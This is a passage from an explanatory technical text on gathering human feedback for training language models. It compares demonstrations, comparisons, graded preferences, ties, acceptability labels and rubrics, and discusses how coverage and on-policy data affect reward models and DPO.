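Labellers can choose only from what the model produces. Suppose a charity wants replies in its own plain, slightly old-fashioned style, and the model writes that way once in 1,000 responses. A labeller who makes 500 comparisons will read 1,000 responses, and there is a 37% chance that none is in the right style.

A demonstration adds the style directly to the data. Its information content in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the model would have written it. A 50-token demonstration contains 100 bits if the model gave each token a probability of one in four, while a comparison provides at most one bit. Much of the information in a demonstration is about wording that nobody cares about, so one demonstration is not necessarily worth 100 comparisons, but it could easily be worth more than three.

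*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) tests how much a model can learn from a handful of demonstrations. Its method, DITTO, first fine-tunes a model on a person's demonstrations. The model then responds to the same prompts, and DITTO pairs its responses with the demonstrations, assuming that the demonstrations are better without asking anyone to compare them. As training continues, the model writes new responses, and DITTO also counts some of the newer responses as better than older ones. DITTO trains the model on all these pairs with direct preference optimization.

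Sixteen people tried DITTO for writing emails. Each supplied four demonstrations, then compared emails from different systems without knowing which system wrote each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, compared with 55.5% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations and 27.3% for GPT-4 with no examples.

To test DITTO against comparisons directly, one author wrote four demonstrations and made 500 comparisons between responses from the 7-billion-parameter model that DITTO started from. Training on the comparisons did not teach the model that author's style, because none of the responses were close to it. It helped to fine-tune the model on the demonstrations before sampling the responses, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 comparisons. If writing takes three to ten times as long as comparing, four demonstrations take as long as 12 to 40 comparisons,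 so the demonstrations were a much better use of time.

This involved only one person, and Shaikh and colleagues call it a preliminary approximation. Personal style is also about the best case for demonstrations. If the aim is to write like a particular person, that person's own emails are the target, so we can safely assume they are better than the model's. That assumption is much less safe for general quality. Llama 2's labellers often wrote no better than the model, so a method that always ranked their writing first would have been wrong much of the time. The DITTO models also lost some general ability. When asked for a program, they often replied that they didn't know how to write code, although switching off the added training for such requests fixed this.

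DITTO gets more out of demonstrations than imitation does, but the gain depends partly on the details of the method. Swamy and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of a similar method, pairing demonstrations with the model's own responses gives, on average, exactly the same training updates as supervised fine-tuning. The proof does not cover DITTO, which uses a different loss and keeps older responses. When Shaikh and colleagues generated all the model's responses at the start of DITTO instead of refreshing them, the model's win rate in a test on emails and blog posts fell from 70% to 57%.

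They also prove that DITTO can write better than the person it learns from, provided that the person's writing is far enough from the best possible and the trained model's is close enough to it. Nobody can check this condition in advance, because nobody has the best possible writing to compare against. But the proof suggests that the skill ceiling comes from imitation, and that a different way of training on the same demonstrations might exceed it.

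### Newer tests, on simulated feedback

Two papers from 2025 compared kinds of feedback more systematically, though in simulated control tasks rather than with text. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, for ten tasks such as making a robot walk or merging into traffic. Descriptions of which situations and actions are good usually worked best, but demonstrations worked best for a swimming robot.

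In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) trained one reward model on both demonstrations and comparisons. When feedback was scarce, this beat the usual method of training on demonstrations first and then comparisons, and a mixture of the two was often better than either alone.

These are reasonable grounds for combining the two kinds of data. They have little bearing on which kind people are better at providing, because both kinds came from programs. The feedback came from programs with access to the true score, and the demonstrations came from programs already trained to do the task well. Such an experiment can't show whether mediocre demonstrators would limit how good the trained model can become.

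### Editing the winner

With language models, the simplest way to combine writing and comparing is to let labellers edit responses. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the successor to Llama 2, labellers chose the better of two responses and, for some prompts, then improved it. The edited response ranks first, the original version of the chosen response second, and the rejected response third.

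A chosen response and its edited version make an especially useful pair because they differ only where the labeller saw a problem. Two separate responses differ in many ways, and the label does not record which differences mattered. Editing also lets a labeller add something that neither of the original responses contains. For example, someone choosing between the two answers about eating socks after meditation could have added that there is no need to eat socks.

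Meta's labellers used a variation on this when teaching Llama 3 to work with tools such as a search engine. They compared two possible messages at each step and edited one if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message, so a bad message did not affect later steps. Meta first trained the model on AI-generated examples of tool use so that there would be less to edit.

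Editing is not always much quicker than writing. Participants in the DITTO email study could start from a GPT-4 draft, but they often changed nearly half of it.

### Who writes and who compares in 2026

When supervised fine-tuning was the main part of the process, developers relied heavily on carefully written human responses. Lambert reports that, apart from comparisons, human effort now goes mainly into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. This fits the ceiling argument, because a model can still learn from an expert's solution to a problem it can't solve, but not from another competent email.

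AI systems now do part of both the writing and the comparing. For Llama 3, Meta found it largely impractical to have people read very long documents, so earlier versions of the model wrote most of the long-document training examples. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 2025 paper on reward models, language models compared responses by following the guidelines written for human labellers, with up to eight labelled pairs as examples. People still decided what counted as better, and the models applied those decisions at scale.

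Nobody outside the leading companies knows how they now divide labellers' hours between writing responses and comparing them. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer has released an open model with all its human preference data and an explanation of how it was collected. Llama 2's ratio of 51 comparisons per demonstration is one of the few public figures, and it is three years old.

### A rule for choosing

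A developer can often choose between writing and comparing by running a small trial. Labellers read a sample of the model's responses to typical prompts and mark the acceptable ones. If the acceptable share is p, a pair of responses contains at least one acceptable response with probability 1 − (1 − p)². If a demonstration takes three times as long as a comparison, comparing yields acceptable responses faster than writing once p exceeds about 18%. If it takes ten times as long, the threshold is about 5%. Below the threshold, labellers should write or edit, and above it they should compare, as long as they can recognise the better response.

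The threshold is rough because it leaves out what a model can learn from which of two bad responses is less bad, and from the extra detail in a demonstration. So it makes sense to add a larger, blind version of Llama 2's 180-example check, in which labellers compare one another's writing with the model's. If the human responses win no more than half the time, the developer should either move those labellers to comparing responses or find people who write better.

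## Wording the comparison: forced choices, strength of preference and ratings

Developers who collect comparisons have to decide what to ask labellers. The shortest version shows them two responses and asks which is better, without letting them decline to choose. The label doesn't record how much better the chosen response is, why the labeller chose it, or whether either response was acceptable. Asking for any of this helps only if the training uses the answer. Lambert describes early work that had people rate their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced every answer to a plain choice before training the reward model.

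### One serious error or one small polish

Suppose a parent asks a model how much paracetamol a toddler can take, and the model recommends ten times the safe dose. Someone else asks for a poem about a goldfish, and the model writes a good one with a slightly clumsy last line. For each prompt, a labeller compares the model's response with an improved version and picks the improved one. Suppose further training can fix either the dose or the last line, but not both.

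Almost anyone would correct the dose, but the dataset contains two labels of the same form, each recording that the improved version was preferred. If the reward model starts with equal scores for all four responses, each label produces a loss of 0.69 and an adjustment of the same size. Someone who chose between correcting the dose and polishing two poems by counting labels would favour the poems by two to one.

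*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) uses a similar example to prove that no training method that uses only choices can always find the model the developer would prefer. Two developers might agree about every pair of responses, though one cares more about the dose and the other more about the poem. Their datasets would be identical, so any method would give them both the same model, and one of them would have preferred a different model.

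This is a worst-case result. A developer who knows that medical errors matter more can give medical prompts extra weight without asking labellers anything. As in Thurstone's method, more consistent choices can also indicate a bigger gap. But nearly everyone would reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake or one with dangerous medical advice, so agreement doesn't show how serious a flaw is. Most datasets also have only one judgement per pair.

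It is less clear how often training faces such a trade-off. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with direct preference optimization, the loss rose on 27 of 100 held-out comparisons. Some of those comparisons may have been mislabeled, in which case a higher loss is not a problem.

### Grading the preference

Llama 2's labellers chose a response and then said whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better (an option that also covered being unsure). Meta fed these grades into the reward model's loss as a margin, m:

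loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

In the larger of two versions it tried, m was 3 for "significantly better", then 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker grades. If the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.31. With a margin of 3 it is 2.13, so training goes on pushing the two scores apart. The accuracy of the resulting reward models on held-out helpfulness comparisons was as follows:

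| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small (up to 1) | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large (up to 3) | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margin raised accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. Accuracy varied far more between the columns. Meta's final helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones, where guessing would get 50%. The labellers' choices on the closest pairs may have been nearly arbitrary, or the reward model may have failed to learn the differences they saw.

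Close pairs also became more common as Llama 2 improved over 14 batches of data, because labellers more often had to choose between two good responses. Without the grades, Meta could not easily have noticed this change.

Grades don't fully solve the paracetamol problem, though. A labeller who has just read two poems may call the one with the better ending "significantly better", meaning significantly better for a poem. To compare the strength of that preference with one about a paracetamol dose, the developer needs a scale that people use the same way for both.

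### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum used money as the common scale. Five labellers went through more than 25,000 pairs and stated how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, although nobody actually paid. The researchers divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so that people who named large sums would not dominate. They then trained on the squared error

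(r(new) − r(old) − w)²

where w is the amount. Replacing the spreadsheet error "#NAME?" with a proper answer about data structures had a value of 6.34. Replacing a chatty explanation of "nuclear family" with a more formal one had a value of 0.13. The labellers estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10% longer than just choosing.

In the cleanest test, two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 trials. Training on plain choices did so in 83.3%, so plain choices were usually enough even in a test designed around trade-offs.

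The results from training a full chatbot were weaker. On held-out pairs, the model trained on amounts favoured the better response 51.6% of the time and the model trained on choices 51.1%, both barely better than guessing. When the researchers gave more weight to the pairs that labellers valued most, the scores were 56.7% and 52.8%. On purely stylistic differences, the model trained on amounts did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. The method is supposed to give up some accuracy on style for more accuracy on substance, but it gained only 2.4 points on substantive differences. The theoretical case for recording strength of preference is stronger than this evidence that it produces a better chatbot.

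*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) infers strength of preference from response time, without asking for it, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. It ranks comparisons by response time only within groups, such as one person's answers, since some people are slower than others. Strength can also help predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If people strongly prefer A to C and only slightly prefer A to B, then B is probably better than C. In simulations, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83% as much data.

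The researchers generated those response times with a formula, and their language-model experiments used agreement between annotators instead. With real text, speed may also reflect how easy an error is to spot rather than how serious it is. A labeller can notice a spelling mistake at once but may have to look up a dose, so the more serious error could produce the slower choice.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

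Ratings also indicate strength of preference, since a 5 against a 2 suggests a bigger gap than a 4 against a 3. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings and preferences collected for the same prompts and responses, to find out which format trains a better reward model. Annotators first rated each response out of 5 on several qualities, including helpfulness. They then said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. After filtering, 7,118 pairs remained.

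The researchers tried three ways of training on the comparisons. One ignored strength of preference, one used Llama 2's margin, and one multiplied the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, so that a "much better" pair counted three times as much as a "slightly better" one. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response.

| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
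|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with a margin for strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |

The best score from comparisons was 0.3 points below the score from ratings, a gap too small to favour either format. Ignoring strength of preference lowered the score more than choosing comparisons over ratings did. Using both formats together worked best, and a further adjustment to the combined model raised its score to 94.1.

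Annotators compared each pair of responses just after rating them, so the comparisons were not independent of the ratings. This may have made the two formats look more alike than if different people had supplied them. The comparisons still added detail, because annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. AI judges have a similar problem with coarse scores. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), scoring responses separately produced ties on 59.8% of pairs, compared with 3.9% when the judge compared them directly.

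*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference between what comparisons and ratings are good for. In the study, 15 experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, both by rating them out of 5 and by comparing pairs. Comparisons scored 0.795 and ratings 0.697 on a measure of agreement about order that runs from 0 to 1. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the researchers report that comparisons kept their advantage when they used equal numbers of each.

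Comparisons alone could not show whether the top painting deserved a 5 or a 3. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the ratings the experts largely agreed on as fixed points and used the comparisons to order the other paintings. A developer could do something similar for chatbot responses by having people rate a small sample carefully and compare the rest.

### Allowing ties

Neither Meta nor Wang's team let annotators call two responses equal. Wang's team wanted to stop them from avoiding a choice and make them look harder for differences. But when the team averaged the annotators' answers, 22% of tasks still showed roughly no preference. The team discarded these tasks, along with another 10% where the answers were too far apart.

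A tie button would record some of this indifference directly, but the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula has no place for a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested two older extensions that do. In the simpler one, from 1967, a judge notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold α:

P(A wins) = σ(d − α), P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

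where d is A's score minus B's, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting α to about 1.1 makes two equally good responses tie half the time. With that threshold, the goldfish poems with scores of 2 and 1 would tie about 42% of the time, and the better poem would win about 48% of the time.

When the researchers marked a winner in closely matched pairs and added them to ordinary direct preference optimization, the models got worse at translation and summarisation. Labelling those pairs as ties and using either extension avoided this. The resulting models did about as well as models trained only on clear preferences, while changing less from their starting point. They were also better at recognising ties. A translation model trained only on clear preferences tended to give one translation a near-certain win even when the two were almost equal.

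The researchers chose these pairs without human tie votes, picking translations with nearly equal automatic scores and summaries that an earlier model scored alike. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports better reward models when training accounts for ties, but an AI labeller supplied those ties because few human datasets include any. So there is decent evidence that a developer should not train on close pairs as if they had clear winners, but little evidence on whether human tie votes are worth collecting for training.

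Ties are useful for testing models because they show when two models are close. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare responses from two anonymous models. Among the most evenly matched models, the median tie rate was 21.1%, and discarding the ties made differences between models look larger than they were.

### Asking whether either response is acceptable

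A tie between two excellent answers is very different from a tie between two terrible ones. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark "neither response is valid" when both answers were too bad for picking a winner to be useful, and excluded those answers from training. It could also have been useful to write demonstrations for the prompts that produced them. The same option would have suited InstructGPT's two answers about eating socks.

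Meta gave labellers separate instructions for helpfulness and safety, since detailed directions for making a bomb can be helpful but unacceptable. In the safety comparisons, labellers also marked whether each response was safe. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, so the "chosen" response in those pairs was still one that Meta would not want its model to give.

Training the safety reward model on these marks as well as the comparisons raised the share of unsafe responses it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. Its accuracy at picking the preferred response barely changed, from 63.7% to 64.5%. This is good evidence for asking about acceptability separately, because the marks taught the reward model where to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, which comparisons cannot do.

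Meta also trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and each was better at predicting its own kind of comparison. Someone must then decide how to combine the two scores. If labellers are asked only which response is "better", each privately decides how to weigh helpfulness against safety, possibly differently each time.

Judgements of acceptability can drift, however. Chatbot Arena lets voters say that both responses are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when most of the votes took place, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

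Harder prompts could produce the same pattern, and the researchers couldn't check this directly because they had no prompt text. But the rise persisted when they controlled for language, topic and difficulty labels, and it also appeared among votes from the same internet address. Voters probably became harder to please as they got used to better models. A developer who collects acceptability labels over a year should therefore keep mixing in the same few old responses to measure this drift. In the Arena data, using other unchanged models to estimate the drift reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 points to 0.19.

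### Reasons and marked passages

Labellers who have already read the responses can also explain their choice, but training a model on these explanations did not improve its score in a study by Wang and colleagues. They trained a model to produce a reason before naming the better response, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained to name only the winner. They had only about 6,600 training tasks, and labellers wrote their reasons in any form they liked, so more structured explanations might work better. Written reasons can still help developers learn what labellers pay attention to.

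CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators attach their reasons to particular passages, which took only 9% longer than a plain comparison. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response. A language model then rewrote these passages one at a time, and each new version was paired with the previous one for training. Counting the original comparison, one annotated pair of responses yielded about 10.4 training pairs instead of one.

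Human judges compared responses from the trained models, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The model trained on step-by-step fixes scored 1634, and the one trained on plain comparisons scored 1465. By the usual Elo formula, the first model would beat the second about 73% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 81%.

The extra pairs were not the main reason for the gain, since the score was still 1620 when the researchers cut the step-by-step pairs down to the same number as the plain comparisons. Pairing each original response with its fully rewritten version gave 1612. The benefit seems to come from having a better response that differs from the original where a person saw a problem, much as when labellers edit the winner themselves. It also depends on the model being able to act on the criticism, and the only model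 tested had 8 billion parameters.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt, with points for each. A rubric for the paracetamol question might give ten points for the correct dose and two for mentioning the child's weight, and take off five for an invented source. If a poem's rubric gives one point for a graceful ending, the points show that the dose matters more, but someone has to set them sensibly across prompts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer can derive a comparison from two rubric scores but can't tell which criteria a response met from a comparison alone.

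Rubrics are better only if people can apply them accurately. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with practising lawyers and 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a client email or revising a contract clause. An AI model wrote responses to each task at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers scored responses against rubrics that other legal experts had written, and also compared responses in pairs.

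Comparisons recovered the intended order much better than rubrics did and took less than half the time. With many judgements pooled per task, the average rank correlation was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The gap was smaller for individual judgements, where comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%.

The test may be somewhat unfair to rubrics, which already existed when the researchers created the quality levels by changing the AI model's instructions. If a weaker version made the same legal points in worse prose, a rubric about legal points should give it about the same score. Still, lawyers noticed differences that were largely absent from the rubric scores, which matters to a developer who wants the model to write like a good lawyer.

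Rubrics are attractive for training because an expert can write a rubric once and an AI model can apply it to any number of responses. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained with rubrics followed instructions better than those trained with preference-based reward models. Rubric quality matters a lot. In *C2* (2026), a reward model became less accurate when it used rubrics it wrote itself, while rubrics from a larger model served as the upper bound.

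Comparing responses is an easy way to check a rubric before using it at scale. An expert compares a few dozen pairs without seeing the rubric scores. If the expert keeps preferring the response with the lower score, the rubric is missing something the expert cares about, and reading those pairs is a good way to find out what.

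## Choosing which prompts and responses to compare

Labellers can judge only the pairs they see, however well a developer words the question. Usually a program picks those pairs by drawing prompts from a pool and sampling two or more responses to each. The pool may lack some types of prompt, such as questions with a false premise, and the samples may leave out responses that people would have preferred. Even when labellers see every response, they may never compare some of them with each other, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons.

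### Four responses in two separate pairs

Suppose a model has written four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D. Labellers choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, and C over D in 73 of another 100. Scores of 1 for A and C and 0 for B and D fit these choices as well as any scores can, since a gap of 1 means labellers have a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring response.

Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves both gaps at 1, so the new scores fit the data equally well. But the original scores make A and C equal, while the new ones make C almost certain to beat A. Subtracting 10 instead makes A almost certain to beat C. The data therefore can't show whether A or C is better. Another million comparisons of the same two pairs would not help, but a hundred comparisons of B with C would.

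This can easily happen when a developer collects comparisons in rounds. If labellers compare two of the old model's responses to a prompt in January and two of the new model's in March, nobody has compared the old model's responses with the new model's. Responses to different prompts don't need to be linked by comparisons, because the next stage of training only involves choosing between responses to the same prompt.

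A chain is enough to put all four responses on one scale, but errors add up along it. Suppose the four are about equally good and the developer collects 600 comparisons. Splitting them evenly between A–B, B–C and C–D gives a standard error of about 0.24 for the gap between A and D, while spreading them evenly over all six possible pairs gives about 0.14. The chain would need three times as many comparisons to match that.

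In practice, a reward model scores all the responses with one network, so it can rank A against C even if no comparisons link them. It might have learned from other prompts that people like accurate answers. But the ranking is then a guess based on resemblance to other examples, and people's choices about these four responses haven't tested it.

### Prompts nobody asked

A reward model also has to extrapolate when a prompt is unlike any in its training data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor to the RewardBench test, built mostly from previously unpublished prompts by real users. Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on it than on the original. The new format also contributes to the drop, because most of the test requires picking the one correct response out of four, where random guessing gets 25% instead of 50%.

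A training experiment in the same paper is more informative. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of one language model, whose average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training. Leaving out three deliberately poor reward models, the results were:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Language model's score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
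| Same model family, different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from a different model | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The two reward models trained on different prompts were less useful than their test scores suggested. This is only weak evidence about prompts, because there were only two such models and their comparisons also differed in other ways. Building the reward model from a different starting model did more harm. The paper calls such reward models "off-policy", but the term refers to their starting model, not to the source of the compared responses, whose effect the experiment did not test.

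### Coverage as a ratio

Researchers measure coverage of responses by comparing how often the trained model produces a response with how often the data contain it:

coverage ratio = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives response y to prompt x, and μ(y|x) is the probability that the process supplying responses for comparison produces y for that prompt. Coverage is good when C, the largest value of the ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x), is small.

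Suppose a certain rambling answer makes up one in 1,000 of the responses in the data. The reward model scores it 10 points too high and scores every other response correctly. Its average squared error on the data is 0.1, which looks fine. But training makes high-scoring responses more common, and once the rambling answer makes up half of the model's output, the average squared error is 50. The answer is 500 times as common as it was in the data, so the error is 500 times as large. In general, the error on the trained model's responses can be up to C times the error on the data, where C is the largest such ratio for any response.

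*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this ratio to explain why RLHF with a reward model often gets better results than direct preference optimization. Unlike direct preference optimization, RLHF samples responses from the model during training. Nobody compares these samples, but RLHF uses them to apply the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Song and colleagues prove that, when the compared responses come from the starting model, direct preference optimization can guarantee a good result only with global coverage. This means that the starting model must give every possible response a probability of at least 1/C, for some constant C. Probabilities add up to 1, so C can't be smaller than the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C must be at least 2.5 billion even if responses are just two tokens long.

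RLHF needs a small ratio only for models near the starting one, meaning those whose KL divergence from it is at most 2R/β. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_start) over the trained model's responses, R is the largest score the reward model can give, and β is the strength of the penalty.

Their counterexample has three responses. The starting model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third. Suppose direct preference optimization makes the first two slightly too unlikely, so that their probabilities add up to 0.98 and the third response gets the remaining 0.02. No comparison includes the third response, so the training loss does not rise. RLHF would sometimes sample that response during training, and the penalty would then make it less likely.

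This is a worst case, and a real language model gives every response some probability. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that C can be very large even near the starting model. The result assumes a limit on the reward model's scores but no matching limit for direct preference optimization, which is reasonable because developers routinely clip or rescale reward scores. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same model however poor the coverage, but they assume that both routes can express the same scores, so the two results do not conflict.

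### Testing the coverage explanation

If the missing penalty is the problem, adding it to direct preference optimization should help. Song and colleagues built a method called HyPO that does this, by sampling from the model during training to measure how far it has moved. They tested it on the Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from starting model |
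|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | Direct preference optimization | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | Direct preference optimization | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The results for general chat were less clear. On one benchmark, HyPO scored 30.7, compared with 28.4 for direct preference optimization and 26.0 for the starting model. On another, direct preference optimization lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO scored 8.09, so the penalty prevented most of the drop but didn't raise the score.

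Swamy and colleagues, whose later paper shares three authors with this one, concluded that coverage explains only part of the gap. Methods like HyPO still do worse than full RLHF. Some methods with no penalty do well on benchmarks, and sampling from the model helps even on tasks with little reason to stay close to the starting model.

The distances in the table also suggest that the ratio is too strict a measure. A KL divergence of 69 means that a typical summary is about 10³⁰ times as likely under the trained model as under the starting one. For a summary of the maximum 53 tokens, that is a factor of only 3.7 per token, but no dataset could contain most of the exact summaries that the trained model writes. If training works anyway, the model must be learning from responses similar to its own.

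*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that direct preference optimization leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response never appears in the data. The theorem can't hold exactly for a neural network, because an update for one response changes weights that also determine the probabilities of other responses.

Song and colleagues give a small example with three responses that differ only in length, where labellers prefer the medium one to the short one. If the model represents quality as changing steadily with length, training on this preference will make the long response more likely and the other two less likely, although nobody has compared the long one with anything. The model has learned something useful from limited data if longer really is better, but it has become worse if the long response is padded.

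### What a fitted score recovers

Pukdee and colleagues find that, for any set of pairs, Bradley–Terry training produces the scores whose predicted percentages come closest to people's actual choices, with each pair weighted in proportion to how often labellers compared it. If no set of scores can match the choices exactly, the developer's selection of pairs affects which scores training produces.

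The score has a simple meaning when the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other:

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x) )

Here p₊ is the response's share of the chosen responses and p₋ is its share of the rejected ones. A response that makes up 6% of the chosen responses and 2% of the rejected ones scores log 3, or about 1.1.

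Editing breaks this independence, because an edited response resembles the one it came from. Pukdee and colleagues therefore warn that the formula may fit edited pairs badly. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted percentages were off by 2.8 points on average when a single score could describe the preferences, and by 6.6 points when it could not. Edited pairs may still be worth collecting because they show what the labeller wants, but the resulting scores could be poor estimates of how often people would choose a response.

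The number of comparisons needed depends on the margins, or gaps between the true scores, and on how well the comparisons connect the responses. For any positive number k, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly is at least

P( |true gap| ≥ k ) − D × complexity / (k² λ)

The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. D is a constant, and λ is the connectivity. Wide gaps between scores help because a moderate error in the scores won't reverse the order.

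Suppose f and g are two possible ways of scoring the responses. We can measure how much they differ on the gaps in the pairs that labellers compared, then divide by how much f − g varies across the responses the developer cares about. λ is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. In the example with A, B, C and D, f could be the original scores and g the scores after adding 10 to C and D. Both give the same gaps in the two compared pairs but different gaps between A and C, so λ is zero. Unlike a check for chains, this measure also works for a neural network, because it is calculated only over scorings that the network can produce.

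Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested it on pairs from one of them, UltraFeedback:

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

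HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general requests. SHP led to better accuracy than either safety dataset despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to show how much connectivity matters. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

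### Training moves the model away from its data

A dataset with good coverage at the start can become outdated because training changes what the model produces. Christiano and colleagues tested this by collecting all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. The reward model then captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the resulting player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long, repetitive rallies.

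The comparisons in that test came from a program with access to the true score, so human error did not cause the failure. An untrained player rarely keeps a rally going, so the early clips probably contained few examples of endless rallies. In the main experiments, the researchers asked for many comparisons at first and fewer as training went on. The rate of requests had halved by the time the system had run twice as long.

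Meta collected Llama 2's comparisons in weekly batches for similar reasons. Its researchers found that a reward model could quickly become less accurate as the language model's responses changed, so they gathered comparisons of the latest model's responses before each new round of training. For variety, they sampled the two responses in a pair from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness.

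Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, give a mathematical reason to expect large gains from on-policy data. They measure coverage by the features of responses, so similar responses count towards coverage. If the first batch is large enough, training on it moves the model some way towards the best model. The new model's responses then cover the best model's responses better, which makes the next batch more informative.

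As a result, the total number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to C × ln(1/ε). If all the comparisons use responses from the starting model, the number grows in proportion to C/ε² in the worst case. For ε = 0.01, ln(1/ε) is 4.6 and 1/ε² is 10,000. The advantage in practice is likely to be far smaller, because these formulas omit constants and the proof assumes a simple model and choices that follow Bradley–Terry exactly. Kim and colleagues also show that a carefully designed mixture of responses can reach the target in two rounds, so choosing responses well can partly replace collecting comparisons frequently.

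On-policy data can also make things worse. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either a fixed public dataset or the model's own responses. An AI preference model labelled all the pairs. The table shows the change in each model's win rate on a chat benchmark, in percentage points:

| Model | Round 1, fixed data | Round 1, own responses | Round 2 after fixed data, fixed data again | Round 2 after fixed data, own responses |
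|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 (8 billion) | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Llama-3, which had already been trained extensively, gained more from its own responses than from the fixed data in both rounds. Zephyr gained more from the fixed data, which contained responses from other models, in the first round and more from its own responses in the second. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model needs varied responses early on and good ones later. This fits the earlier point that comparing responses works badly when the model rarely produces an acceptable one. Phi-2 changed too little under any treatment to add much evidence either way.

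### When every response is alike

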